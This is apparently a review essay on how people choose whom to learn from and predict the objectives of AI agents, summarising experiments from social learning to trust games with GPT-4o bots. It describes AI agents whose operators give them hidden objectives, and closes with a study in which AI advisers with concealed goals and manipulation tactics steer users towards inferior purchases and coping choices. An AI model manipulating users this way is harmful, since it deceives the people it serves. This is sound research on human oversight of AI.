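The asocial model ignores what colleagues choose. It estimates the reward of each unopened tile from the tiles the player has already opened, giving more weight to nearby ones, and adds a bonus for tiles whose value is still uncertain. Decision biasing, the simplest form of copying, makes the player more likely to choose a tile the more colleagues have just chosen it, regardless of the reward they got. Value shaping adjusts the player's estimate of the tile a colleague chose. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (2020) proposed an earlier form of it. The version for this task raises the estimate if the colleague's reward was higher than the player expected and lowers it if the reward was lower.

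The remaining model, Social Generalization, puts a colleague's results into the same calculation as the player's own. If a colleague finds a rich tile, the estimates for the surrounding tiles rise too. But the model counts other people's results as less reliable:

noise in one's own result = σ²_ind

noise in a colleague's result = σ²_ind + σ²_soc

Noisier results change the player's estimates less. If σ²_soc, the extra noise assigned to colleagues' results, is zero, a colleague's result counts as much as the player's own, and if it is very large, the player practically ignores colleagues.

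Witt and colleagues first let the models compete in a simulated evolution, where the highest scorer in each group of four passed on its strategy with occasional mutations. After 500 generations, every population consisted entirely of Social Generalization players, even the populations that had started with none. When all players had identical grids, value shaping did just as well, so Social Generalization's advantage depends on players having different payoffs.

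In the first experiment, with 128 participants, the statistical comparison put the probability that Social Generalization was the best model for the population at about 0.98. Going by the degrees of freedom in the paper's tests, the model best described 57 participants, which is fewer than half, so the 0.98 is not the share of people who behaved as the model predicts.

After a colleague earned a lot from a tile, people became more likely to open that tile, and the increase was about twice as large for the tiles right next to it. Simple imitation doesn't predict the effect on neighboring tiles, but people would behave this way if they thought a colleague's rich tile was probably near their own.

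However, because the grids were correlated, people would have ended up in the same areas as their colleagues even without looking at them. A second experiment, with 132 participants, measured this effect by mixing group rounds with solo rounds in which the colleagues' results were hidden. In group rounds, participants searched about 5.4 tiles closer to a colleague who had just earned the maximum than to one who had earned nothing. In solo rounds, the difference was still about 4.3 tiles. So roughly four fifths of the apparent social learning came from similar grids, and the rest was actual social learning. Participants also earned more in group rounds than in solo rounds.

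People can also ignore others' choices when there is little to learn from them. When Witt and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 156 participants and a correlation of only 0.1 between grids, the asocial model fitted best. Participants had seen fully uncovered example grids before they started, which may have helped them notice how little the grids had in common.

At a correlation of 0.6, people made the opposite error and discounted their colleagues' results far too much. The extra noise that worked best in the simulations was about 3.3, but the people whom the model described best behaved as if it were 12.6. Those who discounted less earned more. Witt et al. suggest that heavy discounting may still be a sensible way to save effort, because people can rely mainly on their own results and turn to others only when their own offer nothing promising.

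If an AI agent is partly misaligned with the person watching it, that is a reason to give its choices less weight, but not to ignore them. Participants had an easier task, though, because the instructions told them the salts were correlated, they saw exactly what each choice had paid, and everyone in the group was about equally similar to them. The owner of the online shop has none of these advantages with her two agents.

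### When everyone wants the same thing

If everyone has the same objective, people only need to judge competence, and they are quite good at picking the better performer. They may pick the better performer even when they could learn more from a worse one.

Participants in *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* (Morishita, Murawski and colleagues, 2025) chose between two partners to learn from. The task had three options, which paid out 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. Participants first watched each partner make 30 choices, then picked one and played 60 rounds alongside that partner. In each round, they saw the partner's choice and whether it paid out before making their own, but never saw the results of their own choices. They did this four times with new partners.

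Both partners were simulated, although participants saw photographs of faces and believed the partners were earlier human players. One partner had little noise in its choices and nearly always took the option that had worked best so far. The other had a lot of noise and chose much more erratically.

Economic models of learning suggest a reason to prefer an erratic, or high-noise, partner: people can watch it try every option and learn the rewards without suffering the losses from bad choices. Morishita and colleagues expected participants to prefer this partner, but the results went the other way. In a pilot study with 20 people, 13 mostly picked the low-noise partner and only 5 mostly picked the high-noise one. In the preregistered main study with 55 people, the estimated effect implies that a typical participant picked the low-noise partner a little over 70% of the time.

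The low-noise partner also earned more, so it isn't clear why people preferred it. Morishita and colleagues analyzed the combined data afterwards and found that a partner's success was the strongest predictor of being chosen. How predictable the partner was mattered less, and how much information its choices provided had no reliable effect. They regard this analysis as exploratory because the experimental design linked low noise to success.

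Participants also may not have been making a mistake. There were only three options and their payoffs never changed, so a competent partner soon found the best one, and participants had little reason to learn more about the others. An erratic partner should be more valuable when payoffs shift, and the paper proposes testing this in a follow-up. The economic argument works only if the watcher can see results as well as actions.

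People who had picked both types of partner at least once also imitated the low-noise partner's choices considerably more than the high-noise partner's. This makes sense when the person and the partner want the same payoff, but a competent misaligned agent would look just as steady.

The partners in that experiment were falsely presented as human. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) used actual machines as demonstrators and tracked what happened to the machines' strategy after they were removed.

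Participants had to find a profitable ten-move route through a network of linked nodes. Each move gained or lost points, and players could see only the links leading out of their current node. An obvious strategy, taking the largest gain at every move, earns at most 2,000 points. Accepting three losses of 50 points can earn 2,650, because those moves lead to a part of the network where every move earns 400. People dislike losses and almost never find this strategy, but a small neural network learned it in about five minutes by training on a thousand networks.

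Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three of the eight first-generation players were trained machines. The other 15 were entirely human, and the study had 1,155 human participants in total. From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five players drawn at random from the previous generation and picked one to learn from. Participants knew that some players might be machines, but all replays ran at the same speed so that timing wouldn't reveal which ones. They watched the chosen player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the same network alone. They did this for four networks before recording solutions for the next generation on networks they hadn't seen.

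About 87% of participants chose to learn from the player with the highest score. In the second generation of the mixed populations, 90% picked a machine. By the fifth generation, every player's chain of demonstrators led back to a machine.

In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, the machines' strategy survived in every later generation. In the other 6, some people learned it but it died out. Only one of the 600 participants in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In each later generation of the mixed populations, 30% to 50% of participants wrote that they were accepting losses on purpose. Many of them had therefore understood the strategy as well as copied it.

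Without the scores, people might have made very different choices about whom to copy. If a machine took three losses in a row while a cautious player collected 200 points a move, the machine would have at most 1,050 points after six moves, and the cautious player would have 1,200. The machine would pull ahead only on the seventh move. Someone who inferred its objective from the opening moves would probably conclude that the objective wasn't to earn points or that the machine was very bad at earning them. A score covering all ten moves corrects this impression.

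Picking the highest scorer was the right rule in this experiment because the designers had trained the machines to earn the same points that participants were paid for. The experiment included no case in which the rule would have failed. If a published score measures something slightly different from what a user wants, the same rule leads her to the agent that is best at what the score measures rather than at what she wants. Brinkmann and colleagues also ran simulations in which scores were noisy or learners were bad at telling successful players from unsuccessful ones, and in those simulations the better strategy did not spread.

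### Does copying require working out a goal?

In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) use simulations to argue that people may not need to infer someone's objective to learn from them, because much simpler habits might be enough.

The simulated learners searched for rewards in a grid with walls. They spent ten rounds with an expert that had already practised there for 120 rounds, then another ten alone. The learners did not infer what the expert wanted or believed. Some tended to step towards the expert, while others added a small bonus to the value of any move they saw it make. Each habit had two versions, one for learners that repeat moves that have led to rewards and one for learners that build a map of the grid and use it to plan.

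While the expert was present, every learner that had one did better than those without, and the learners using the bonus matched the expert. After the expert left, the learner that had only stepped towards it and had no map collapsed, doing worse than if it had always learned alone. The learner that stepped towards the expert and also had a map did very well, and eventually overtook those that used the bonus. The planners' maps also became more like the expert's, although the planners never tried to infer its mental state.

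So copying can pass on real understanding without any inference about goals. But the expert and the learners were rewarded for the same things. The expert's moves would have earned the same bonus even if they led to squares worth nothing to the learner. Keßler and colleagues also note that they didn't include a learner that infers goals, so their simulations can't show which approach works better.

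One variation hints at the effect of a mismatch. After the expert had left, the experimenters swapped the values of two of the four reward squares, so part of what the learners had picked up from it was now wrong. Their scores fell, and those with a map recovered after a few more rounds. They could keep trying because a bad round did them very little harm, whereas the shop owner can't delete her old database several times to see which plan works.

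Some strategies fall between blind copying and full inference. A participant in the gem experiment could keep a tally of what each agent's gems would have been worth to her and follow the agent with the higher total. She would pick the aligned agent both when the gems are hidden and when they are new. If she also assumed that agents which make the same choices are alike, she would pick the right new agent too. She could do all this without inferring any agent's reward function. The results of Taylor-Davies and colleagues are good evidence that people use their own values to choose whom to copy, which the blind habits in the simulations cannot do. But the results don't show whether people infer objectives or keep a tally.

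The two can differ when the watcher has to predict what an agent will do next. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* reports four experiments on such a case, with 321 American participants. They had to reach a treasure chest, and sometimes a coloured barrier was in the way. To pass it they needed an amulet, which only one of several wizards had. Other characters on the map were heading for chests of their own and usually knew which wizard to visit. Participants lost 1 point for each step they watched a character take, 3 points for each step they took themselves, and 5 points for talking to a wizard. Walking three squares to the wrong wizard and talking to him therefore wasted 14 points, the same number they would lose by watching 14 steps.

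Whether watching is worth it depends on what the other character wants. One that needs an amulet will lead the watcher to the right wizard. One that is heading for an open chest will not. The paper's model of an ideal participant calculates the cost of watching agent j as

Σ_i p_i × ( c × T_i + C_i )

Each i is a guess about the agent's goal and beliefs, and p_i is the probability that the guess is right. T_i is the number of steps the participant would have to watch to learn what she needs to know, c is the cost of each step, and C_i is the cost of her own trip afterwards. She should watch if the total is less than the cost of setting off at once.

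Suppose she would lose 34 points by setting off now. If the other character needs the amulet, watching it for four steps will reveal the wizard and reduce the loss from her own trip to 20 points, for a total of 24. If it doesn't, she will waste two steps before she realises, for a total of 36. With these invented numbers, she should watch if the chance that it needs the amulet is above one in six.

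The model closely predicted how long people would watch, with an agreement of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. None of its settings had been adjusted to fit the participants. Versions that left out either the reasoning about goals or the weighing of costs scored 0.21 at most.

The comparison puts the version without goals at a slight disadvantage. It had to decide at the start of each trial whether to watch, and then watch for a fixed time, whereas people could stop whenever they had seen enough. This restriction must explain some of its poor fit, and a similar version that could stop early might fit much better.

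In the fourth experiment, participants could watch either an expert, who knew where the amulet was, or a novice, who had to try the wizards one by one. They knew which was which. When the map had few wizards and the novice was standing near one, participants preferred to watch the novice. Its next move after talking to the wizard would show whether it had found the amulet, and ruling out one of only a few wizards narrowed the search a lot. When the map had many wizards, ruling one out hardly helped, and participants watched the expert. Simple rules like "watch the expert" or tallying past results don't predict this reversal.

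These experiments measured whom people watch, and choosing whom to copy may work differently. People also watched more than was optimal under the model, perhaps out of caution or curiosity. Still, the experiments are the best evidence in this dispute that people think about an agent's goals when those goals affect their own choice.

People don't always do this, however. Taylor-Davies and colleagues cite an earlier finding that children prefer to copy adults even when another child knows more. Keßler and colleagues cite research finding that people will copy a demonstrator's actions even when they are plainly irrelevant to the result, while chimpanzees are more inclined to pursue the same goal in their own way. Individuals also differ. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that a substantial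 proportion of participants, but far from all, switched between relying on their own experience and on other people's behaviour, depending on which had been predicting better.

People probably tally each agent's results when they can see them, and think about the agents' goals when the tally doesn't settle whom to copy. This is risky with an AI agent, because a run of good results doesn't show that the agent shares the user's objective. Someone who had inferred the agent's objective might foresee a conflict.

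### Demonstrators labelled as AI

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have recorded whom participants copied after watching agents they knew were AI systems and working out the agents' objectives for themselves. Brinkmann and colleagues came close, but their participants didn't know which players were machines and had no reason to doubt the objective.

Related studies suggest that labelling an agent as an AI or a human could affect whether people copy it. Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, gave 354 participants opinions from either an AI or other people. Participants who felt socially excluded conformed less to the AI's opinions than others did, but their conformity to human opinions didn't fall in the same way. Whether the question was objective or a matter of taste made no significant difference.

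People may also weigh competence differently when they work with an AI system than when they pick a demonstrator from a list of scores. In *Human–AI collaboration* (2026), participants played a game alongside various AI partners. A partner's productivity poorly predicted how much people liked it. They preferred partners that respected their intentions and left them something useful to do, and they particularly disliked falling behind the AI. Liking a partner isn't the same as copying it, but someone who works with an AI agent every day has many impressions of it besides its score, while participants in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment knew almost nothing else about a demonstrator.

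## What people assume about an AI they have not watched

The shop owner has to choose between her two agents without having seen either one move a database. She might assume that an agent would do what she would do in its place, judge it by other AI systems she has used, or go by what somebody tells her about its values. Researchers have studied all three approaches, though in experiments with very different tasks.

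### Assuming it would choose as you would

In a January 2025 experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, 300 people living in the United States made nine economic choices for small amounts of real money. They then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen on behalf of a busy user who faced the same problems. Participants could read the chatbot's instructions, which contained nothing about the user's tastes. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, although nobody told participants which model it was. Participants earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average answer.

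Most of the problems were matters of taste, such as how much to bet or how much to give to a stranger. Two were games against other participants. One was a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose out if both do it. In the other, players tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess. These are the average results for seven of the nine problems:

| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | The AI's choice |
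|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens in 60 days that would be as good as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens given away out of 100, if the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
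| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. The researchers' score for this amounts to

r = |P − X| / ( |P − X| + |P − Y| )

where P is the average prediction, X the average human choice and Y the AI's average choice. A score of 0 means that people expected the AI to choose exactly as people do, and 1 means that they predicted its choices perfectly. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20.

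In the first bet, people expected the AI to bet more than they did, but it bet far less. Their score of 0.15 still suggests that they had some idea of how the AI differed from them, because the formula uses only distances and ignores direction. In the other eight problems, they got the direction right but greatly underestimated the difference.

These averages depend on the model. The researchers also compared the predictions with the choices of three other models from the same period. Most scores were again low, but in a few cases the predictions were closer to the AI's choices than to people's. GPT-4o is now an old model, and people may be better or worse at predicting its successors.

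Another finding depends less on the model. People who bet or gave more themselves also expected the AI to bet or give more. To measure this, the researchers fitted a line for each problem j:

P_ij = α_j + ρ_j × X_ij + error

People who chose higher amounts themselves also tended to predict higher amounts for an AI they had not watched, a pattern the researchers call self-projection. In the betting and giving problems, each extra token in a person's own choice went with a prediction 0.35 to 0.49 tokens higher. Correcting for careless answers raised this range to between 0.41 and 0.55 tokens.

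Participants always made their own choices first, so they might have remembered their answers and repeated them as predictions about the AI. To check, the researchers also had them predict how much of 200 tokens the AI would give away, a tenth problem that participants had not faced themselves. People who had been generous in the other giving problems expected the AI to give more. The amount they gave out of 100 tokens explained 18% of the variation in these predictions, while neither betting problem explained more than 4%. So people seem to attribute a trait such as generosity to the AI, rather than just repeat a remembered number.

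It is less clear whether this is a mistake. Someone who doesn't know what the chatbot chose might reasonably use her own choice as a clue, since developers train these models on human writing and she is human. That alone would produce a slope above zero. She could still give the clue too much weight, but we can't determine from the slope how much is too much.

In a follow-up experiment, 300 new participants predicted the choices of other people instead of an AI's. On average, the slopes for the AI were 0.87 times as large as the slopes for other people, so people relied on their own choices almost as much when predicting the AI. But predictions about people were much more accurate, so relying on one's own choices apparently works fairly well for predicting people and badly for predicting GPT-4o.

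Experience with AI didn't seem to help. Participants who used AI tools at least two days a week projected about as much as the others, and their predictions were no more accurate. The same was true of those who paid for a subscription. People may have similar trouble judging an AI's competence. The paper cites a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues in which participants saw how an agent did on one task and predicted how it would do on another. Their predictions were good when the agent was human but poor when it was a language model.

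### When the assumption is costly

People who expect an AI to be more like them than it is will hand over too many decisions. The researchers show this by extending their model of delegation, in which the AI takes the action ω + b(ω) in situation ω. They add a number θ for the person's own taste, so that the right action for her is ω + θ. She expects the AI to choose

ω + r × b(ω) + ρ × θ

If r is 1 and ρ is 0, she predicts it correctly. If r is lower, she underestimates its bias, and if ρ is higher, she thinks it partly shares her taste. Her loss is the squared distance between the AI's action and the right one. When the AI's biases average out to zero across situations, the losses from delegating are

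loss she expects = r² × E[b²] + (1 − ρ)² × θ²

actual average loss = E[b²] + θ²

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shop owner has to decide how many days to keep the old database after the move, and that her loss is the square of the number of days she is off. The right number depends on technical details. If she doesn't study them, her best guess will typically be 10 days off, for an average loss of 100. She is also cautious, and wants 15 days more than a typical owner would in the same situation. An AI that picks exactly the right number for a typical owner will leave her 15 days short, for a loss of 225. But if she assumes the AI is half as cautious as she is (ρ = 0.5), she expects to be only 7.5 days short, for a loss of 56. If studying the details is too much work, she will therefore delegate and lose 225, when she would have lost an average of 100 by guessing.

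An even more cautious owner, who wants 21 extra days, would do better because her taste is far enough from the AI's that even she can see the mismatch. She expects the AI to leave her 10.5 days short, for a loss of 110, so she makes her own guess and loses only 100.

Improving the AI can also make people worse off. Suppose an AI always deletes the old database 21 days too early for an owner with typical tastes. She foresees only half of that error, so she expects to lose 110 by delegating and makes her own guess instead. If the developer reduces the error to 19 days, she expects to lose 90 and delegates, but she actually loses 361.

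Nobody in the experiment delegated anything, so these losses are only theoretical predictions. The model also covers only one decision, so it leaves out that an owner who lost her records once would presumably be more careful the next time.

### Placing a new agent in a group

People can use projection when they know nothing about an agent except that it is an AI. Often they know a bit more, because it resembles agents they have met before. Taylor-Davies and colleagues extended their formula for copying a single agent to cover this case.

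In the extended model, every agent belongs to a hidden group. The group influences the agent's utility function, U, and also some visible cue, φ, such as its colour, but determines neither completely. An observer sees only cues and behaviour, and has to work out from them which groups exist and what their members tend to like. She doesn't know in advance how many groups there are. The model assumes that a newcomer is more likely to belong to a large group than a small one, and always leaves some probability for a group she has never met. When she sees a stranger with cue φ, she calculates

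p( U | φ ) ∝ Σ_z p( U | group z ) × p( φ | group z ) × p( group z )

For each group z, she estimates how likely a member is to have this cue together with each possible objective, and she gives more weight to common groups.

Suppose the watcher in the gem game from earlier has learned that 90% of red agents share her preference for gem A, but only 20% of blue agents do. The two groups are equally large. She meets a reddish-purple stranger, and that colour is three times as common among red agents as among blue ones. The stranger is therefore red with probability 0.75, and shares her preference with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.73. Copying its next choice is worth 7.04 points to her, compared with 5.50 for copying an agent she knows nothing about.

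This calculation does not use her own colour. The model therefore differs from ingroup bias, the habit of learning from people in one's own group, which psychologists have found in many experiments with children and adults.

### Three experiments with coloured strangers

In the paper's first experiment, which involved no groups, participants again followed one of two agents to a hidden gem, and 126 of 144 paths matched the aligned agent. The two hidden-gem levels in the 2023 gem experiment had the same total, and that experiment also had 150 British participants and the same bonus rate. The two papers probably report the same data, so the later result shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

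The second experiment had 150 new participants. They collected items that varied in colour and shape, and learned by trial and error that only one of these features affected their points. Next they watched two grey agents, "Alex" and "Bob", choose items. They then chose between mystery boxes after seeing which box each agent went to, and 69% of the participants' paths matched the agent that shared their preference.

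In the next part, participants watched two reddish agents and two bluish ones choose items. Nobody told them that the colours meant anything. Finally, they watched two newcomers, one from each group and visibly marked as such, and chose between mystery boxes. In the 2023 study, participants could recognise newcomers only by their choices, and in the last level barely half followed the right one.

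Taylor-Davies and colleagues varied the colour of the participant's own marker and whether the groups differed on the feature that affected the participant's points. In this table, "red" means the group that shared the participant's taste. Where the groups differed only on the other feature, the researchers randomly chose which group to call red.

| Did the groups differ on the feature that mattered? | Participant's own colour | Paths that matched the red stranger's |
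|---|---|---|
| No | None | 63 of 120 |
| No | Random | 57 of 120 |
| Yes | None | 98 of 124 |
| Yes | Red | 91 of 116 |
| Yes | Blue | 83 of 120 |

Ingroup bias predicts only the fourth row. Participants ignored irrelevant groups, even when they belonged to one. When red was useful, they mostly followed the red stranger. Blue participants did too, though somewhat less often, so a few may have been reluctant to go against their own colour.

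Surprisingly, when the groups were useful, people followed the right agent more often among those they had not watched than among the two they had watched. This may be because they had more practice by then. Alex and Bob were also both grey, so participants had to remember which name went with which taste, and colours may be easier to remember.

The researchers also tested rules that ignore preferences, such as alternating directions, going to the nearest box, or copying whichever agent came first or last. Where the groups were useful, the group model predicted most participants' choices better than any of these rules did. Participants whose choices fitted the model more closely also scored higher.

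However, a simpler explanation was still possible. Participants might have counted how often they had agreed with each group and followed the one with the higher count, without thinking about what the groups liked. The third experiment tested this with 60 people. The red group now liked yellow items and circles, and the blue group liked green items and triangles. Each participant agreed with one group about colour and the other about shape. Before every choice, the experimenters told participants which of the two features differed between the boxes.

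Participants switched which group they followed depending on whether the boxes differed in colour or shape. When the boxes differed in colour, 63 of 87 paths matched the group that shared their colour preference, and when they differed in shape, 60 of 87 matched the group that shared their shape preference. Someone who kept a single tally would have followed the same group throughout, since participants had seen three choices about colour and only two about shape. Participants with a coloured marker of their own also switched, with 55 of 90 paths matching the first group when colour differed and 68 of 90 matching the second when shape differed. Their marker had the second group's colour, which may be why they followed the first group less reliably.

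A participant who kept separate tallies for colour and shape would have switched too. Taylor-Davies and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test it, because they think it is essentially the same as learning what each group likes. That seems fair for choices as simple as these. Their significance tests are a more serious problem. They treat each path as independent, although every participant contributed several, so the weaker results are less certain than they look. The large differences in the second experiment would probably remain significant under a stricter test.

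The groups were also much simpler than real ones. There were only two, they didn't overlap, and all agents were equally competent. Nobody had a reason to feel loyal to red or blue, although the paper cites an experiment by Montrey and Shultz in which people favoured their own group even though the groups were just as arbitrary.

### Learning what bots are like

People already have opinions about AI as a group. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) used a partner-choice game to study how these opinions change with experience. A "selector" started each round with 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. Points given away tripled to 30, and the candidate decided how many to return. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates the same question and read their replies. Each mixed group had five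 selectors, five human candidates and five bots that ran on GPT-4o. The candidates were anonymous and changed from round to round, so selectors could learn what candidates were like in general but couldn't build a relationship with one of them. The three studies had 975 participants in total.

In the first study, bots were much better partners than human candidates, returning 19.1 points on average compared with 11.4. They were also easy to spot in principle, because their replies were about two and a half times as long as humans' replies. But when selectors weren't told which candidates were bots, they picked bots in 41% of rounds and humans in 45%. Always picking the candidate with the longer reply would have got them a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one.

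Selectors failed to judge human and bot candidates separately. A stingy human lowered their expectations of both groups, and a generous bot raised them. Selectors eventually expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from humans, greatly underestimating the bots and slightly overestimating the humans.

In the second study, some groups saw an icon that showed whether each candidate was a human or a bot. At first, the icon made selectors less likely to pick bots. In the opening two rounds, they picked bots 36% of the time and humans 53%, even though they expected slightly more points from the bots (a difference too small to be statistically reliable). So their reluctance didn't come from expecting fewer points from bots. Perhaps they disliked having a machine as a partner, or felt less sure of their predictions about one.

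By the second half of the game, selectors had switched to favoring bots, picking them 54% of the time and humans 39%. They had learned that bots kept their promises and that humans often didn't. The third study, which lasted 18 rounds instead of 10, found the same reversal. In this longer game, selectors came to pick bots more often than humans even without the icons, though more of them also stopped investing and kept their points.

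The icons helped because they marked a real difference, and because selectors saw at the end of each round what both candidates had decided to return. The shop owner will never find out what the agent she rejected would have done. The bots also all ran on the same model, and none had a selfish objective. If half of them had been selfish, the label "bot" would have covered two kinds of partner, and selectors would probably have confused them as they confused bots with humans when there were no icons.

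### Is a model's maker a good clue?

The shop owner usually knows more about an agent than that it is an AI, such as which company made the underlying model, or the model's family or version. None of these studies tested whether people use such labels or whether they should, so the answer here is an inference from the group model.

In that model, a cue is useful if agents that share it also tend to share objectives on the matter at hand. An AI's exact version is potentially a much better cue than the colours in the experiments, where red agents only tended to like the same things. Two copies of one model with the same instructions are practically the same agent, so someone who has watched one has more or less watched the other.

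The maker should be a weaker clue. Models from one company probably share much of their training, but models from different companies also share some traits. Jiang and colleagues gave the instructions from their game to five other leading models. All of them wrote longer replies than people did, and all but one returned more points. A selector in that game who already knew the candidate was an AI would have learned little more from knowing its maker. Size may also matter. In the economic choices, people's predictions were closer to what the smaller models from OpenAI and Google chose than to what the larger ones chose, but that comparison included only four models.

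Even an exact version could be misleading. Operators can give the same model different hidden instructions, so that one copy works for the shop owner and another for the storage firm. Extra training can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly, as happened with the insecure computer code. A company can also put a trusted name on a new model that behaves quite differently. None of this could happen with the coloured agents, because the experimenters had tied the colours to the groups.

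The third experiment with coloured strangers suggests that a group can be right about colours but wrong about shapes. Similarly, if earlier models in a family were careful with code, the shop owner has some reason to expect the next model to be careful with her database, but she has learned much less about whether it will recommend the cheapest storage.

### Being told what an AI values

Somebody could also tell the shop owner what an agent values. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tested how people respond to this kind of information. They had 149 people from India and the United States each write two short texts, such as a piece about a favourite food or a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested continuations of up to ten words, which they could accept by pressing a key.

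Some participants first saw bar charts of the AI's values, such as the importance it gave to family, work and religion. To make the charts, the researchers asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, at least ten times each. They call these values "framed" because they don't claim the answers reveal what the model really values or how it behaves.

Gao and colleagues measured reliance as the share of the finished text that came from the AI. Reliance was 36% among participants who saw no charts and averaged about seven percentage points lower, a 20.1% reduction, in the three groups that saw them. Only one of these groups differed significantly from the participants who saw no charts. Its members saw the AI's values before answering any questions about their own, and their reliance was 24%, a 34.6% reduction. Their writing was also more personal,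 with 60% of their texts containing specific details or anecdotes, compared with 39% among participants who saw no charts.

The other two groups first answered the same questions about themselves. One group then saw only the AI's values, and the other saw them next to the participants' own. If the 20.1% is a simple average of the three groups, reliance in these two fell by only about 13%, which could easily be chance. Even the significant result is less secure than it looks, because the statistical test counted each participant's two texts as separate evidence, although someone who accepts many suggestions in one text will probably accept many in the next.

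It is unclear whether the reduction depended on how much people agreed with the AI's values. Gao and colleagues expected participants who could compare the AI's values with their own to notice the differences and rely on it even less, but these participants did not. However, among everyone who saw the charts, people whose values differed more from the AI's relied on it less, especially if the differences were on social questions.

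Agreement may explain this second result, but people whose values differ from GPT-4o's may also find its suggestions less useful whether or not they have seen a chart. To rule this out, the researchers would need to check whether the same pattern appears among participants who saw no charts. They collected the necessary answers from those participants but left them out of this analysis. Nationality may also play a part. Indian participants took 44% of their text from the AI and Americans 18%, and the reported analysis does not adjust for country.

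The charts may have worked just by reminding people that an AI can have values. They probably didn't work by helping people spot suggestions that conflicted with their values, because most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the charts. If a reminder was enough, a chart of made-up values might have worked just as well. We can't tell from this experiment, because every participant who saw the AI's values saw the same ones.

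## What happens when an AI's objective is concealed

People who saw charts of an AI's values had some information about them, but an operator's hidden instructions can give an AI an objective that its user doesn't know about. Human advisers can have concealed objectives too, and psychologists studied how people cope with them long before chatbots existed.

### Players who knew the adviser had his own incentives

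In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014), 16 pairs of young men played a betting game. In each of 192 rounds, the player predicted whether a lottery would come out blue or green. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which were never better than 75 to 25. The adviser, who sat opposite, received a hint that was right 80% of the time. He held up a blue or a green card, and could hold up the wrong one on purpose.

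The adviser's payments sometimes gave him a reason to mislead the player. The player gained a point for each correct prediction, lost one for each wrong prediction, and earned a bonus for finishing above 65 points and a larger one for finishing above 115. The adviser earned his largest bonus if the player finished between 35 and 50 points, and a smaller one if the player finished between 95 and 110. At the start, both men wanted the score to rise, but their interests diverged once it reached 35. The player didn't know the adviser's ranges, but the experimenters truthfully told him that the adviser had undisclosed incentives and that the adviser's intentions might change.

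Diaconescu and colleagues modelled the player's belief that the advised colour would win as

b = ζ × (estimated accuracy of the advice) + (1 − ζ) × (odds of the advised colour on the pie chart)

where ζ is the weight he gives to the advice. The average ζ was 0.39, so players generally relied more on the pie chart. Suppose the pie chart gives the advised colour only a 35% chance. With a ζ of 0.39, a player who thinks the adviser is right 90% of the time will put the chance at 56% and follow the advice. If he thinks the adviser is right half the time, he will put it at 41% and bet the other way.

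In the best-fitting model, players also estimated how changeable the adviser's intentions were. The more changeable the intentions seemed, the less consistently players acted on their estimate of his accuracy.

Players followed advice roughly to the extent that they believed the adviser wanted to help. Four advisers tried to help throughout and gave correct advice in 85% of rounds. Three others tried to confuse the player from the start and were right 56% of the time. Their players gave the advice less weight, 0.19 on average. The experimenters also occasionally asked players whether the adviser was helpful, misleading or uninformative, and the answers matched the model's estimates well.

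However, recognising a bad adviser only partly protected the player. The three advisers who caused confusion from the start were the only ones to earn the largest bonus. Their players had rightly learned to ignore them, but were left with only the pie chart, which wasn't good enough to get their scores past 50.

With only 16 players, the differences between kinds of adviser are uncertain. Players' beliefs about an adviser's intentions are also hard to separate from their beliefs about the adviser's accuracy. As a check, each pair played another version in which the adviser wore a blindfold and drew cards from decks that were right either 80% or 20% of the time. Players gave this advice a weight of 0.28, and Diaconescu and colleagues conclude that people rely more on advice that somebody gives intentionally. But players also had to work out which decks were good, so the advice may have been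 harder to use.

These players had two advantages that users of AI systems often lack. They knew the adviser might be working against them, and they saw after every round whether his advice had been right.

### When nothing prompts suspicion

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied people who had neither advantage. They gave 233 participants three hypothetical problems each, about either a purchase or an emotional difficulty such as a conflict with someone. Every problem came with four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. The inferior options included products that were excessive or made the buyer dependent on them, and ways of coping such as self-blame. Participants rated the options, discussed the problem with an AI adviser, and then rated the options again.

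One AI adviser tried to benefit the user. Another had a concealed objective of steering the user towards an inferior option. A third had the same kind of objective and a set of established psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt trips. Nobody told participants that an adviser might have its own objective.

| Result | Neutral adviser | Concealed objective | Concealed objective and tactics |
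|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to an inferior option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to an inferior option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option, financial | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the best option, emotional | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Called the adviser helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called the adviser helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

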